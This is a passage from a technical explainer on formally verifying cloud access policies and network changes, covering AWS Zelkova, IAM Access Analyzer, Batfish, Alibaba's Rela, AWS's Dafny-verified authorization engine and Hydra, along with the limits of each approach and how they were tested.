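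If BlockPublicPolicy applies to only one bucket, a person who can edit that bucket's policy can give themselves permission to turn the setting off and then attach a public policy. AWS therefore recommends turning the setting on for the whole account, and organisations with many accounts can now impose it on all of them. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access*, new buckets have had the feature on by default since April 2023.

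The feature covers only policies and lists attached to the storage. According to the documentation, customers should separately check the policies attached to their own users and encryption keys.

Another limit is that "public" describes a whole bucket. The bucket in the running example is public by design because anyone can read the website's pictures, so its owner can't attach its policy with BlockPublicPolicy on. With the setting off, nothing would stop the edit that shortens "images/\*" to "\*" and exposes the backups, because the bucket is public both before and after. The company could move the backups to a separate bucket and turn the setting on there, or compare every new policy with the upper limit described earlier.

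### Speed and scale

In 2018, Zelkova handled a few million to tens of millions of questions a day. By 2022, AWS's analysis of access policies generated a billion SMT queries a day. Much of this growth came from checks that ran automatically whenever a policy changed. Few customers would have run them by hand.

*Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the newest figures, which are for the harder task of analyzing several policies together. Across a million randomly chosen requests, the tool had a median response time of 182 milliseconds and answered 99% within 349 milliseconds. In 2018, Zelkova answered 99% of its questions within 160 milliseconds.

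### Several policies at once

Zelkova examines one policy at a time, but AWS often consults several before it grants a request. One policy may be attached to the bucket and another to the user, and the user's organisation may set an upper limit on what its members can do. Separate proofs about these policies don't automatically establish what the policies allow together.

Barnett and colleagues demonstrate this with a role called Ace in account 111 that wants to read a bucket called Photo in account 222. (A role is an identity that people or programs can take on.) There are three cases:

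| Case | Ace's own policy | The bucket's policy | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | None | Lets account 111 read | Denied |
| B | Lets Ace read Photo | None | Denied |
| C | Lets Ace read Photo | Lets account 111 read | Allowed |

When the bucket's owner grants access to account 111, that account's administrator can pass the access on to the account's roles. The administrator has done so in case C but not in case A.

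When Zelkova checks each policy separately, it returns yes for Ace's policy and no for the bucket in both case B and case C. In case B, the bucket has no policy that could allow the request. In case C, the bucket's policy doesn't allow it because it names account 111 and not Ace. But AWS denies one request and allows the other, so no rule for combining the two answers can be right in both cases.

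Barnett and colleagues solve this by asking about the bucket's policy twice, once with Ace as the principal and once with the account. If U stands for the formula of Ace's own policy and B for that of the bucket's policy, and no deny statement matches, AWS grants the request exactly when

U(Ace) ∧ (B(Ace) ∨ B(111)).

IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer builds formulas of this kind for all of AWS's policy types and uses Zelkova for each individual policy. Its model closely follows the structure of the real authorization program so that a reader can match the two line by line.

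To test the model, they generated about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests, chosen to cover every way the individual decisions can interact. The model and the real program agreed on all of them. A third program, which they wrote from AWS's public documentation, got two unusual cases wrong, and AWS has since corrected the documentation. The match between the model and the real program is good evidence that the model combines decisions correctly, but the tests did not check whether Zelkova handles single policies correctly.

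Amazon uses the tool to find everyone who can reach its most sensitive data, such as payment and health records. Another team uses it to check changes to organisation-wide limits before applying them. The upper part of that check confirms that the new limits don't permit access that should never exist, and the lower part confirms that they don't block access that applications need. In 2025 the tool was still internal, and Barnett and colleagues were working on versions for customers.

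### Would a simpler check do?

Practitioners outside Amazon disagree about whether formal verification is necessary here. *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* (2022), a conference talk by a student researcher at UCLA, describes a simplified reconstruction of Zelkova and argues that its formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". Securosis' *Block Public Access Without Pissing People Off* argues that there are so many ways to expose a bucket that even AWS needs automated reasoning to tell whether one is public.

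The examples in this section allow a rough test. A very simple check would flag any statement that allows everyone to do something without a condition:

| Policy | Simple check | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exam policy Y | Public | Public |
| Anyone in one organisation | Not public | Not public |
| Alice with six restrictions | Not public | Public |
| Message queue with "ForAllValues" | Not public | Public |
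| Everyone, with a deny for outsiders | Public | Not public |

The check gets three of the five policies wrong, and two of its mistakes leave something open to the world. But each mistake is easy to fix without an SMT solver. A list of trustworthy attributes fixes the Alice example, and a special rule handles "ForAllValues". A short program could also recognise common deny statements, and even the address example needs little more than adding and subtracting ranges.

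Difficult policies are also rare in Amazon's own data. Bouchet and colleagues settle the common case by simplification, without a solver, and the same simplification settled about two-thirds of the 700,000 policies in the address experiment. In a sample of two million questions from 2018, the special solver for difficult patterns was the fastest only 525 times, or about once in 3,800. At that rate, AWS would meet hundreds of such cases for every million questions, though a company with a few hundred policies might never meet one.

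A solver's advantage is that it handles all the combinations in the same way. In a simple checker, every special rule needs its own argument that it misses nothing, which gets harder as the rules interact. The method of Bouchet and colleagues uses simple reasoning where that is provably enough and passes everything else to the solver. That seems the right design for a gate that refuses changes on behalf of millions of customers. For occasional audits at a small company, a good list of patterns would probably find most problems, as claimed in the talk.

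A company outside Amazon has also built a checker on Z3. Stedi sells software that stores and processes other companies' data, and it wanted to prove that its employees could not read that data. Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023), in *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*, describe how they compare a list of forbidden permissions, F, with the policies of each role, R:

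- If F ∧ ¬R has no solution, the role can do everything on the list, and the result is "allowed".
- If F ∧ R has no solution, the role can do nothing on the list, and the result is "prohibited".
- If both formulas have solutions, the role can do some of the things on the list, and the result is "inconclusive".

Stedi checked which roles other than its customers' could read and write files, and expected three "allowed" roles and no "inconclusive" ones. It found one inconclusive role, whose policy let it read any file but not write. Testing reading and writing separately for each role would have found this too, and AWS offers a simulator that tests individual requests. But a simulator needs a file name, and if a role can read only one customer's files, a test with another customer's file will not reveal that access.

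Stedi's program is much less complete than Zelkova because it ignores conditions and bucket policies. On 1,000 artificial policies, its median time was 58 milliseconds and 90% of the checks finished within 265 milliseconds, but the slowest took 12.6 seconds. Jeon and colleagues had also seen policies that took a minute or more, and they attribute most of the delay to wildcards.

A newer proposal is to simulate all the layers of policy together. *Trust Issues* (2025), another conference talk, does this to answer questions such as who can access a given bucket. This avoids the mistake of judging each policy alone. It may work well for checking what a company's own roles can do, because the company can list all of those roles, though not every outsider who might send a request.

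*Stop Guessing and Start Proving* makes two further criticisms. The first, that some customers could not use Zelkova directly, is less of a problem now that AWS offers custom policy checks, including one added in July 2024 that determines whether a policy grants public access. The second is that a proof is only as strong as the property it establishes, and comparing policies makes broad properties hard to write. For example, the university's boundary policy restricts the action that reads the current version of a file and allows every other action, but S3 has a separate action for reading older versions. If a policy let everyone read those, the comparison would not detect the problem, and strangers could still download last year's exam, or an earlier version of this year's if a teacher had since corrected it.

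## Who decides which properties to check?

In the exam example, a solver could correctly prove the wrong statement because whoever wrote the university's boundary policy had overlooked one action. No verification tool can check a property that nobody has formulated, so the value of a proof depends on where its property came from. An engineer can write the property, or the provider can fix one for all its customers. A tool can also draft statements about a policy for a person to accept or reject. For a change to the network, an engineer can specify what the change should alter without describing the whole network.

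### Properties that engineers write

The first version of Batfish took properties as formulas in first-order logic. Brown and colleagues found that network engineers could not be expected to write or read these, so they replaced them with queries in which engineers fill in sources, destinations and packet types. But engineers think of their requirements in English, and "hosts A should reach hosts B" has at least four readings. Suppose the website in the running example has two web servers and two database servers, and consider two different faults:

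| Reading | One web server reaches both databases, the other reaches neither | Each web server reaches one database, and not the same one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every web server reaches every database server | Fails | Fails |
| Some web server reaches every database server | Holds | Fails |
| Every web server reaches some database server | Fails | Holds |
| Some web server reaches some database server | Holds | Holds |

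If an engineer picks the wrong row, the verifier correctly checks a property the engineer didn't intend. The danger is greater with isolation. "The internet should not reach the databases" has to mean that no outside machine can reach any database, which is the negation of the last row. The negation of the first row would hold as soon as one outside machine could not reach one database. There are even more possible readings if the sentence also has to cover packets and paths, for example whether every packet must arrive or only ordinary web traffic.

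A precise property can still produce useless results. Batfish considers all packets, including many that nobody wants delivered. If the property is that host A can reach service B, Batfish may report that

- A's packets don't arrive if they carry a forged source address, because the first switch drops them;
- they don't arrive if they come from a low-numbered port, because a firewall in front of B blocks those;
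- they don't arrive if they are marked as replies to a connection that B never opened.

The network correctly drops all of these. Brown and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect engineers to write a property narrow enough to exclude every such case. The behaviour may come from a device's default settings or from a part of the configuration that another team manages. Engineers can easily miss a real fault in a long list of harmless violations.

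Batfish now has separate queries for separate tasks, such as checking that clients can reach a service and checking that nobody can reach it. Each query has its own default limits. When an engineer asks whether all hosts can reach one another, Batfish starts only from connections that seem to face hosts or the outside world, and uses only source addresses that are likely to occur there. It also shows a packet that gets through next to one that doesn't, so an engineer can see that the source port is the problem if that is the only difference between them.

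Brown and colleagues report that the defaults work well in a large majority of cases. But a default limit becomes part of the property being checked, even if the engineer is unaware of it. Ignoring forged addresses makes sense when checking whether customers can connect, but it would weaken a security check because attackers can forge addresses. Batfish uses different defaults for the two kinds of check.

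Engineers also have to know what their network is supposed to do. According to Brown and colleagues, organisations that generate their configurations automatically are more likely to check how traffic travels from end to end. Most others check simpler properties, such as whether any two machines share an address, and the effects of the change they are making, such as whether traffic has left a link they are about to shut down. When engineers first run Batfish on an old network, it always finds errors, which they often leave alone because a repair might break something else. They are more willing to fix errors that a recent change introduced.

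### Properties that the provider fixes

"No public access" requires no work from the customer, because AWS defined it once for everyone.

Such a property can cover only what nearly every customer would call a mistake. For example, a policy that lets every employee read the payroll files does not grant public access, and AWS cannot know that the company would object to it. Even violations of Batfish's built-in properties are not always mistakes in the operators' view. The university operators objected to every multipath violation but to only a minority of the failure violations.

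### Findings that a person judges

IAM Access Analyzer, which AWS launched in December 2019, requires less work from customers than writing their own properties and reflects their circumstances better than a fixed property does. (IAM, short for "identity and access management", is AWS's permission system.) Backes, Berrueco and colleagues explain in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* that it replaces the question "is this policy correct?" with "who has access?". Customers receive a short list of findings and decide which are intended.

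Their example is a policy with three statements about two virtual networks, vpc-a and vpc-b, and two organisations, o-1 and o-2:

1. Allow requests from vpc-a or vpc-b.
2. Allow requests from members of o-2.
3. Deny requests from vpc-b unless they come from members of o-1.

It takes some thought to work out who gets in. Listing every possible request is hopeless, since there are 10¹² possible account numbers alone. Access Analyzer therefore collects the values that the policy mentions and turns them into predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on one field of a request. Here the network is vpc-a, vpc-b or something else, and the organisation is o-1, o-2 or something else. Choosing one predicate for each field gives nine combinations, called cubes, and Zelkova determines whether the policy allows any request in each:

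| | o-1 | o-2 | Any other organisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vpc-a | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| vpc-b | Allowed | Denied | Denied |
| Any other network | Denied | Allowed | Denied |

The five allowed cubes describe the policy exactly, but the whole top row can be summarized as "anyone in vpc-a has access." The number of cubes also grows quickly. A policy that tests six fields against three values each has 4⁶ = 4,096 of them.

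Stratified predicate abstraction avoids most of this work by starting with the broadest description and narrowing it only where necessary. For each description, Zelkova checks whether the policy allows a request that fits it but none of the narrower descriptions below it. If so, the description becomes a finding; otherwise, the narrower ones replace it.

1. The search starts with "any network, any organisation". The only requests that no narrower description covers come from an unnamed network and an unnamed organisation, and the policy denies those. The search moves on to four narrower descriptions: vpc-a, vpc-b, o-1 and o-2, each with the other field left open.
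2. The policy allows requests from vpc-a by members of unnamed organisations, so "vpc-a" becomes a finding. It also allows members of o-2 from unnamed networks, so "o-2" becomes another. The descriptions "vpc-b" and "o-1" are too broad, because the policy denies unnamed organisations in vpc-b and denies o-1 in unnamed networks.
3. Narrowing these two leaves only one combination that the existing findings don't cover, which is o-1 in vpc-b. The policy allows it, so it becomes the last finding.

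This takes six queries instead of nine, and the customer sees three findings. Access is open to anyone in vpc-a, to members of o-2, and to members of o-1 in vpc-b.

The finding about o-2 is slightly too broad, because the policy denies members of o-2 who come from vpc-b. An exact finding would need the words "except from vpc-b", but Access Analyzer uses only positive statements because they are easier to judge. The error is safe because the findings together cover every request the policy allows, as Backes and colleagues prove. A customer who accepts every finding can therefore accept the whole policy.

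But the missing exception can hide a later change. Suppose an engineer edits the deny statement so that it exempts o-2 as well as o-1. Members of o-2 can now gain access from vpc-b, yet the algorithm produces the same three findings, because the finding about o-2 already covered these requests. A customer who had accepted that finding while relying on the exception would get no new finding.

To test the method, Backes and colleagues drew 1,387 policies at random from those in use and kept the 165 that had at least ten possible findings. For 64% of these, the list of findings was at most a fifth as long as the list of possible findings. Each finding took less than 0.43 seconds, apart from one policy that needed 2.3 seconds. The study did not measure how well people judge the findings. Someone still has to recognise, for example, that o-2 is a supplier whose contract ended last year.

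Access Analyzer repeats the analysis whenever a policy changes, so its warning comes after the new policy is in force. Customers archive findings about access they intended and edit the policy to remove the others. Originally the tool reported only access from outside the customer's account or organisation. It can now also report which of the customer's own users and roles can reach selected storage and databases, by evaluating several policies together.

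### Specifying the change

Engineers often find it easier to describe what a change should do than what the whole network should do. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Network Verification*, describe a change to the backbone that connects Alibaba's data centres. Some traffic from region A to region D was passing through region B, on the path A1–B1–B2–B3–D1, where each label stands for a group of routers. The engineers wanted it to take A1–A2–A3–D1 instead, and all other traffic to stay where it was. They needed four attempts over three weeks:

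1. They added the traffic's addresses to a list of permitted ones on A2. Nothing moved, because the routers in region B announced these addresses with a high preference, which outweighs a shorter path.
2. They raised the preference on A2 and lowered it in region B. The traffic moved, but a typing error on B2 also diverted other traffic.
3. They fixed the typing error and then noticed that the traffic they had moved was taking a detour from A3 through B3. An old mistake in the link costs made this route look cheaper. The detour had been there in the second attempt too, but they had missed it among all the other differences.
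4. They corrected this as well, and the change worked.

Alibaba's engineers had a verification tool, but they used it to check broad, lasting properties, such as "always block remote logins from outside", which none of the three failed attempts violated. To catch the failures by checking only the new network, they would have had to specify the correct path for each of about a million classes of traffic. Instead, they compared the simulated paths before and after each attempt by eye. A comparison can show tens of thousands of differences, and an experienced engineer can review only tens of classes a day, so engineers sometimes check just a sample.

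Rela, the tool that Xu and colleagues built, automates this comparison. It applies a transformer, R, to the old paths and tests whether the result matches the new ones. Roughly,

old paths ▷ R = new paths,

where ▷ means "apply R to every path on the left". The engineer writes only R. For the change above, it looks like this, slightly simplified:

```
a*      : preserve
a1.*d1  : any(a1 a2 a3 d1)
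d*      : preserve
>>
.*      : preserve
```

Each line gives a pattern for a stretch of path and what should happen to it. The first three lines together cover traffic that passes from A1 to D1. This traffic must now take A1–A2–A3–D1, whatever route it took between A1 and D1 before, while the stretches before A1 and after D1 stay the same. The engineer doesn't need to know what those stretches are. The line after ">>" requires the paths of all remaining traffic to stay the same.

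Suppose a packet enters at x and its old path was x–A1–B1–B2–B3–D1–y. R turns this into x–A1–A2–A3–D1–y. After the second attempt, the simulated path was x–A1–A2–A3–B3–D1–y, so Rela reports the packet and both paths. To compare all paths at once, Rela converts each side of the equation into a finite automaton that reads a path one router at a time, then tests whether the two automata accept the same paths.

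The engineers' request to move the traffic to the new path didn't specify whether the traffic had to use every possible path through the routers in A1, A2, A3 and D1, or just some of them. Rela's "replace" command would require all of them, whereas "any" is satisfied by some. The engineer still has to choose, but with only five lines to write, there is time to think about each one.

Xu and colleagues reran the old attempts through Rela. For the first, it reported 15 violations of the intended move and 17 of the last line. The 17 came from simulator errors or harmless side effects, so the researchers added a clause allowing those violations. For the second attempt, Rela reported 15 violations of the move and 24 of the last line, which exposed the detour and the typing error together and would have made the third attempt unnecessary. The final version passed Rela's checks without anyone having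 to inspect the paths. The researchers knew in advance what was wrong with each attempt, so this is only modest evidence that engineers using Rela would have reached the final version as quickly.

They also wrote specifications for all the complex, high-risk changes to this backbone that a committee had reviewed over seven months. The backbone has more than 1,000 routers, and the changes numbered in the tens.

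| Result | Share of changes |
| --- | --- |
| Rela could fully express the intended effect on traffic | 97% |
| The specification had fewer than 10 terms | 93% |
| The specification had a single term, "nothing changes" | about 50% |
| The check took less than 20 minutes | 80% |

Half of the high-risk changes in the study were supposed to have no effect on traffic. Engineers often tidy up routing rules that many routers depend on, and some of the changes would have moved traffic in ways that could have caused an outage. Most of the changes that Rela could not fully express needed a limit on the number of paths, which some routers require.

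The 20 minutes don't include simulating the old and new networks, which takes another 140 minutes. The researchers had no record of the network as it was before each change, so they timed every check on one recent snapshot. The study therefore shows that the specifications are short and practical to check, but not how many bad changes they would have stopped. The researchers, not the network's engineers, wrote the specifications, and the term counts leave out any clauses for harmless side effects. Still, the line that preserves all other traffic matters, as Hoyan approved a bad change when an operator left out the equivalent requirement.

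A specification that keeps all other paths the same also preserves existing mistakes. If outsiders can already reach a private region, it requires that they still can, and Rela would report a violation if the change blocked them. Broad properties of the kind that Alibaba's engineers already checked are therefore still necessary.

Rela treats a path as a list of places, so it can't express what happens to a packet's header on the way. *Network Change Validation with Relational NetKAT* (Xu, Kincaid and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to traces, which record both the header and the location at every step. The equation has the same form. An engineer who adds encryption between two offices can specify that packets follow the same routes as before, with the same addresses, but are encrypted at the routers in between. Other specifications cover a new firewall rule, a tunnel that wraps packets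 in a second header, and address translation. For example, an engineer who turns off a translation rule can check separately that traffic without the translated address is unaffected and that outsiders can no longer get in through that address.

The extra detail makes Relational NetKAT about 50 to 60 times slower than Rela, but it still checks each class of Alibaba's traffic in well under a second, and many processors can check different classes at once. On a smaller network with address translation and tunnels, checks took 7 to 29 seconds. Neither tool handles firewalls that keep a record of earlier connections.

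### New permissions

Access Analyzer's counterpart for permissions is its check for new access, which uses Zelkova to test whether an edited policy is no more permissive than the existing one. It returns PASS if the edit grants nothing new and FAIL otherwise. In an example from AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, the old policy lets each user start and stop virtual machines tagged with that user's name. The new version allows the same actions but drops the tag condition. The check returns FAIL because users could now stop one another's machines.

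The same check can enforce a fixed upper limit on permissions. The engineer submits a reference policy in place of the existing one, and every later edit has to stay within the reference policy. In AWS's example, the reference policy allows everything except handing certain sensitive roles to a server or program. Without this limit, a developer could give a powerful role to a server they control and use its permissions.

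The two uses can give opposite answers. Take the storage bucket in the running example, with the upper limit that anyone may read the images and the database server may do anything:

| Edit | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "images/\*" becomes "\*", which exposes the backups | FAIL | FAIL |
| The database server may now also delete old backups | FAIL | PASS |
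| Anyone can already read the backups, and the edit only reorders the statements | PASS | FAIL |

Comparing a configuration with its previous version needs no preparation, but the check accepts any mistake already in that version, as Rela does. It also rejects every new permission, including the one the engineer meant to add, so a person has to review each new permission. A fixed limit lets engineers make any change within it, but someone has to write the limit and keep it up to date. Neither check rejects an edit that removes all access.

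Rela's specifications are more exact because they can require one particular change and nothing else. Engineers can get close to this with Access Analyzer by adding the intended permission to a copy of the old policy and submitting that copy as the "existing" policy. The check then passes the intended permission and fails any other addition.

Another check takes a list of forbidden actions and fails any policy that grants one of them. AWS's example forbids switching off or deleting CloudTrail, the service that records what users do in an account. The list has the same weakness as the university's boundary policy. CloudTrail keeps its records as files in a storage bucket, and a policy that let someone delete those files would pass, because deleting files isn't on the list.

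## When can a verified result be wrong?

Even a well-chosen property can fail in the running system after a tool has proved it. Suppose Tiros and Zelkova have proved that no stranger can reach the databases in the running example or read the backups. This is true of the live system only if

- the model describes the routers, firewalls and other components correctly;
- the program that decides each access request follows the same rules as the model;
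- the solver has made no mistake;
- the configuration that the tool examined is the one now in force.

A proof about a configuration takes all of this for granted, so engineers have to establish it in other ways, mostly by testing.

### Does the model match the routers?

Brown and colleagues found that most of Batfish's modelling errors came from router behaviour that the manufacturers had never documented. For example, an engineer can tell a router to filter a neighbour's BGP announcements with a route map (a named list of filtering rules) that nobody has defined. The manuals don't specify whether the router will then accept every announcement or reject them all. Changes in router software rarely caused errors, although people often expect them to because a minor update may alter what a command does.

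A wrong assumption about how a router behaves can hide a serious fault. If Batfish had assumed that the router would reject everything, it would have missed the misspelled filter name in the university network.

At first the developers dealt with such cases as they came up, but by 2019 they were looking for them in advance. Network engineers build a small test network in an emulator, which runs the manufacturer's own router software on an ordinary computer. They configure a feature in the recommended way and then in several unusual ways. The developers compare the routes that the emulated routers compute, and the results of ping and traceroute, with Batfish's predictions. They repeat the comparisons every day to catch old errors that a change to Batfish might bring back. Batfish also has two separate programs for following packets, one for whole sets and one for single packets, and comparing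 their results has exposed mistakes in features such as address translation.

Users now report few modelling errors, but this method depends on engineers thinking of unusual configurations. *Metha* (Birkner, Brodmann and colleagues, 2021) generated unusual configurations automatically and compared three well-known verification tools with real router software. It found errors in the models of all three, and the tools' developers confirmed most of them. Alibaba continuously searches for flaws in Hoyan's models because each manufacturer's devices behave differently (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2020).

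Brown and colleagues point out that even a faulty model can be useful for finding serious mistakes. That is a good argument for using Batfish to look for mistakes, but a weaker one for relying on it when it finds none. An engineer can confirm a reported violation by sending the packet, but has no particular packet to test when Batfish reports no violation.

Ye, Tafoya and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, interviewed network engineers and concluded that hand-written models are the main reason so few networks use verification. They propose emulating the network instead and checking the tables the real router software computes. But each emulation, like a Batfish simulation, covers only one environment.

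Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever (2026), in *Self-evolving network verifiers*, keep the model but use a reference, such as an emulator, to correct it. For one configuration and one environment e, let r₁, r₂ and so on be the routes that the reference computes, and m₁, m₂ and so on the corresponding unknowns in the model. Then

e ∧ (r₁ = m₁ ∧ r₂ = m₂ ∧ …) should have a solution, and

e ∧ (r₁ ≠ m₁ ∨ r₂ ≠ m₂ ∨ …) should have none.

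If the first formula has no solution, the model rules out what the routers really do, so a verifier could use it to prove a property that the real network violates. If the second formula has a solution, the model allows routes that never occur, which can cause false alarms.

When a test fails, a coding agent (a language model that edits and runs programs) changes the verifier's model. A second agent reads the new code and writes harder tests. The prototype added three routing features to a small verifier for $19 to $42 each. For one feature, the agents at first followed the published standard, which ranks two route attributes in the opposite order from the reference, and the tests exposed the difference. In most runs, the second agent found failures after the model passed all the initial tests.

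However, the reference for two of the three features was Batfish, not an emulated router, so the new model would have copied any mistake in Batfish. Protogeros and colleagues acknowledge that passing the tests shows agreement only in the cases tested. They add, fairly, that hand-written models also lack proofs.

### Does the enforcing program match the model?

Although AWS knows how its own software works, Zelkova could still differ from the authorization engine, the program that enforces access policies. The engine decides about a billion requests per second for more than 200 services. If the two treated a wildcard differently, Zelkova's proofs would describe rules that AWS doesn't enforce.

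*Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys et al., 2025) describes how AWS replaced its authorization engine. The old engine was about ten years old, and its developers found it increasingly hard to be sure that a change would not disrupt customers. Over four years, AWS wrote a new one in Dafny, a language in which programmers write a specification next to the code and a solver helps prove that the code meets it.

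The core of the specification, which combines the allow and deny statements into one decision, is short. Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether a statement matches. The specification of wildcard matching is only about ten lines long, but running it could take exponential time. The engine instead uses a method that runs in quadratic time. This method takes 220 lines, half of which exist only for the proof. Dafny proves that it gives the same answer as the specification for every pattern and text.

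The engine has to run as Java code, so the team also wrote a compiler that turns Dafny into Java that the old engine's maintainers could read and review. The proof doesn't cover the whole route from policy to decision:

| Claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The Dafny code gives the answer that the specification requires for every request | Proof |
| The specification has expected properties, such as a deny overriding every allow | 52 proofs |
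| The specification describes what the old engine did | Testing |
| Java's standard libraries behave as the proof assumes | 1,557 lines of assumptions, supported by testing |
| The compiler preserves the meaning of the code | Testing on random programs, automatic checks and human review |

The third claim needed testing. Comparing an early version of the specification with the old engine on generated requests exposed 13 differences. In 2023, AWS ran the new engine alongside the old one on live traffic, a method called shadow testing. The old engine still made the decisions, and AWS recorded any disagreement. AWS started with 0.1% of the samples and gradually increased to 100%. Over eight versions, the team found seven mismatches, all caused by the specification.

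One mismatch concerned dates. The team had dropped milliseconds from the specification because a new policy can take seconds to spread through AWS anyway. But the old engine compared milliseconds, which sometimes changed its decision. No proof would have caught the difference, because the new code did exactly what the specification required.

The last version of the new engine agreed with the old one on 10¹⁵ live samples, which is less than 12 days of traffic at a billion requests per second. If mismatches occur at random, this result rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one mismatch every four days. AWS switched to the new engine in early 2024 and ran the old one alongside it for another month, again without finding a difference.

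These tests would not reveal mistakes that both engines share. The proof also doesn't cover Zelkova, which translates policies into formulas with its own code. AWS can now compare Zelkova with a precise specification, but Chakarov and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

The developers of Cedar, AWS's open-source language for access policies, proved properties of a model, wrote the real program by hand, and compared the two on random inputs. Shah (2024), in *A Lean Formalization of Cedar*, reports that the comparisons found 25 bugs and failed proof attempts found 4. Proofs alone would have missed most of these bugs, but the numbers don't show that testing is better, because the two methods find different kinds of mistake.

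### Can the solver be wrong, or too slow?

When a solver finds a solution, a simple program can check it by putting the values into the formula. It is much harder to check an answer that no solution exists, which is the answer that proves a property. Some solvers can write out a proof for another program to check, but this takes time, and a customer who has just edited a policy is waiting for the result.

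Since Zelkova uses whichever of its solvers answers first, a mistake in any of them can become Zelkova's answer.

AWS wanted to replace CVC4, one of Zelkova's solvers, with its successor, cvc5, partly because cvc5 can produce proofs. Its engineers compared the two on about 15,000 of Zelkova's slower questions, with a limit of 30 seconds. cvc5 solved some questions that CVC4 could not, but timed out on others that CVC4 had solved. The engineers fixed the cause, but CVC4 was still twice as fast on many of the easier questions, so AWS kept it and added cvc5. In early tests, a later version of cvc5 was again better on some questions and worse on others. AWS has to fix bugs in each old version it keeps.

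The same engineers also shuffled the parts of each formula and renamed its variables, which doesn't change its meaning. cvc5 then ran out of time on some questions it had answered before. Protogeros and colleagues found an even larger effect when two coding agents wrote models of the same routing feature. Both models passed all their tests, but on a network of 18 routers one finished in 0.16 seconds and the other had not finished after 20 minutes.

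AWS counts a policy as public when its solvers run out of time. This rule is sound because AWS never labels a bucket "not public" without a proof, but it can lock out people who should have access. Suppose a partner company reads files from a bucket whose owner turned on RestrictPublicBuckets, and AWS installs a solver that is slower on this policy. The check times out, the bucket counts as public, and the partner loses access, although nobody changed the policy. Internet-connected devices also depend on these checks, so a slow solver could keep people with smart locks out of their homes. AWS therefore considers even one such regression unacceptable.

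A cautious checker can cause an outage when it cannot reach an answer. Oracle's Network Path Analyzer can return "Indeterminate" and leave the decision to an engineer, but an automatic gate must either allow or refuse the change. Allowing it risks exposing data, and refusing it risks cutting off legitimate users. Refusing can also prolong an existing outage if the gate times out on the change that would repair it. False alarms from a faulty model can have the same effects, because they make the gate refuse safe changes.

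The authorization team had similar trouble with its proofs, since Dafny also relies on an SMT solver. At one stage, most changes to the code or the tools broke at least one proof, often for no apparent reason, which delayed deployments by up to 14 days. The team reduced the number of fragile steps from 41 to 4 by rewriting the most fragile proofs so that the solver had less to work out.

### Is the snapshot still true?

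Many organisations check every change made through their approved process, but engineers also make changes outside it. Brown and colleagues call such changes common in most networks. Suppose an engineer opens port 22 on the web servers by hand during an emergency and never records it. The company's configuration files still show the port as closed, so a check of those files passes. A relational check of the next edit passes too, because the port is closed in both versions of the files.

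Organisations can find such changes by regularly checking a snapshot of the live configuration, and some do this even though they already have a change gate. IAM Access Analyzer similarly re-analyses all policies from time to time, in case it has missed a change. Neither method prevents the change, so the port may stay open until the next check.

A verified result can also be wrong for a short time after an edit, because a new access policy can take seconds to spread and some of AWS's servers may still apply the old one. If a script removes public access from a bucket and immediately uploads a confidential file, a stranger might be able to read it for a moment, even though Zelkova has correctly proved that the new policy forbids this.

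A change with several steps also passes through intermediate states. In the running example, suppose the database servers need updates from one server on the internet. The engineer plans to add a route through a NAT gateway and to narrow the outbound firewall rule so that it allows only the update server and the storage service. The internet addresses that the databases can contact depend on which steps have taken effect:

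| | Old firewall rule | New firewall rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old routes | None | None |
| New routes | Any web server | The update server only |

The required property is that the databases can contact nothing on the internet except the update server. It holds before and after the change. But if the route takes effect before the firewall rule, an intruder on a database server can send data to any web server until the rule also takes effect. If the firewall rule takes effect first, the property holds throughout.

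A tool can also check the intermediate states if it is given the order of the steps. Ten steps in a fixed order produce nine intermediate states. If the steps can take effect in any order, as when software applies them in parallel, there are up to 2¹⁰ − 2 = 1,022. Routers also need time to settle after each step, but Minesweeper examines only stable states, and the tests by Protogeros and colleagues compare only the routes a network finally settles on.

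### Checking packets as they travel

*Hydra* (Renganathan, Rubin and colleagues, 2023) avoids the need for an accurate model by checking every packet as it crosses the network. The paper reports a growing view among large operators, including Google and Microsoft, that the most important failures now often come from faults in switch hardware and software, not from simple misconfiguration. Some of these faults, such as memory errors, don't appear in any configuration file.

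An operator writes a check in a small language called Indus. Hydra translates it into P4, a language for programmable switches, so that it can run alongside the switches' normal forwarding program. Consider a provider that rents out whole servers and must keep its customers' traffic apart:

1. The first switch looks up which customer owns the port where the packet arrived, and writes that customer's number into the packet.
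2. The last switch looks up who owns the port through which the packet is about to leave. If the owner is a different customer, the switch drops the packet.
3. Otherwise, the last switch removes the number and sends the packet on.

The check doesn't depend on how the switches choose the packet's path, so the same bug is unlikely to affect both.

Hydra also detected a known bug in Aether, an open-source platform for private mobile networks. Aether's operators decide which applications each group of phones may use. To save memory, the switches split these rules between two tables. One table, shared by the whole group, assigns a number to each application. The other lists which numbers each phone may use.

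In the example, the operator allows port 81, and the shared table gives it the number 2. Phone A connects and receives permission for number 2. The operator then widens the rule to ports 81 and 82, which get the number 3. When phone B connects, the control software adds the new entry to the shared table with a higher priority. Phone A's packets to port 81 now get the number 3, for which phone A has no permission, so the switch drops them even though both the old and the new rules allow them. The fault appears only while a phone that connected before the edit and one that connected after it are both connected. A check of the operator's rules would miss it, but a tool that read both switch tables during that time could find it.

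Hydra found the fault by comparing the switch's decision with the operator's rule for each packet. It reported the dropped packets but couldn't deliver them. It is therefore more useful for isolation, where dropping a forbidden packet prevents the harm, than for keeping services available.

The checks added little overhead in the tests. The most demanding of the 11 raised the use of the switch's packet-header memory from 44.5% to 52.1%, and delays did not noticeably increase, but the test traffic was far below what the switches can carry. Renganathan and colleagues concede that a check can itself contain bugs. It also relies on tables that the control software fills in, so if the table of port owners is wrong, the switch may drop legitimate packets or let forbidden ones through.

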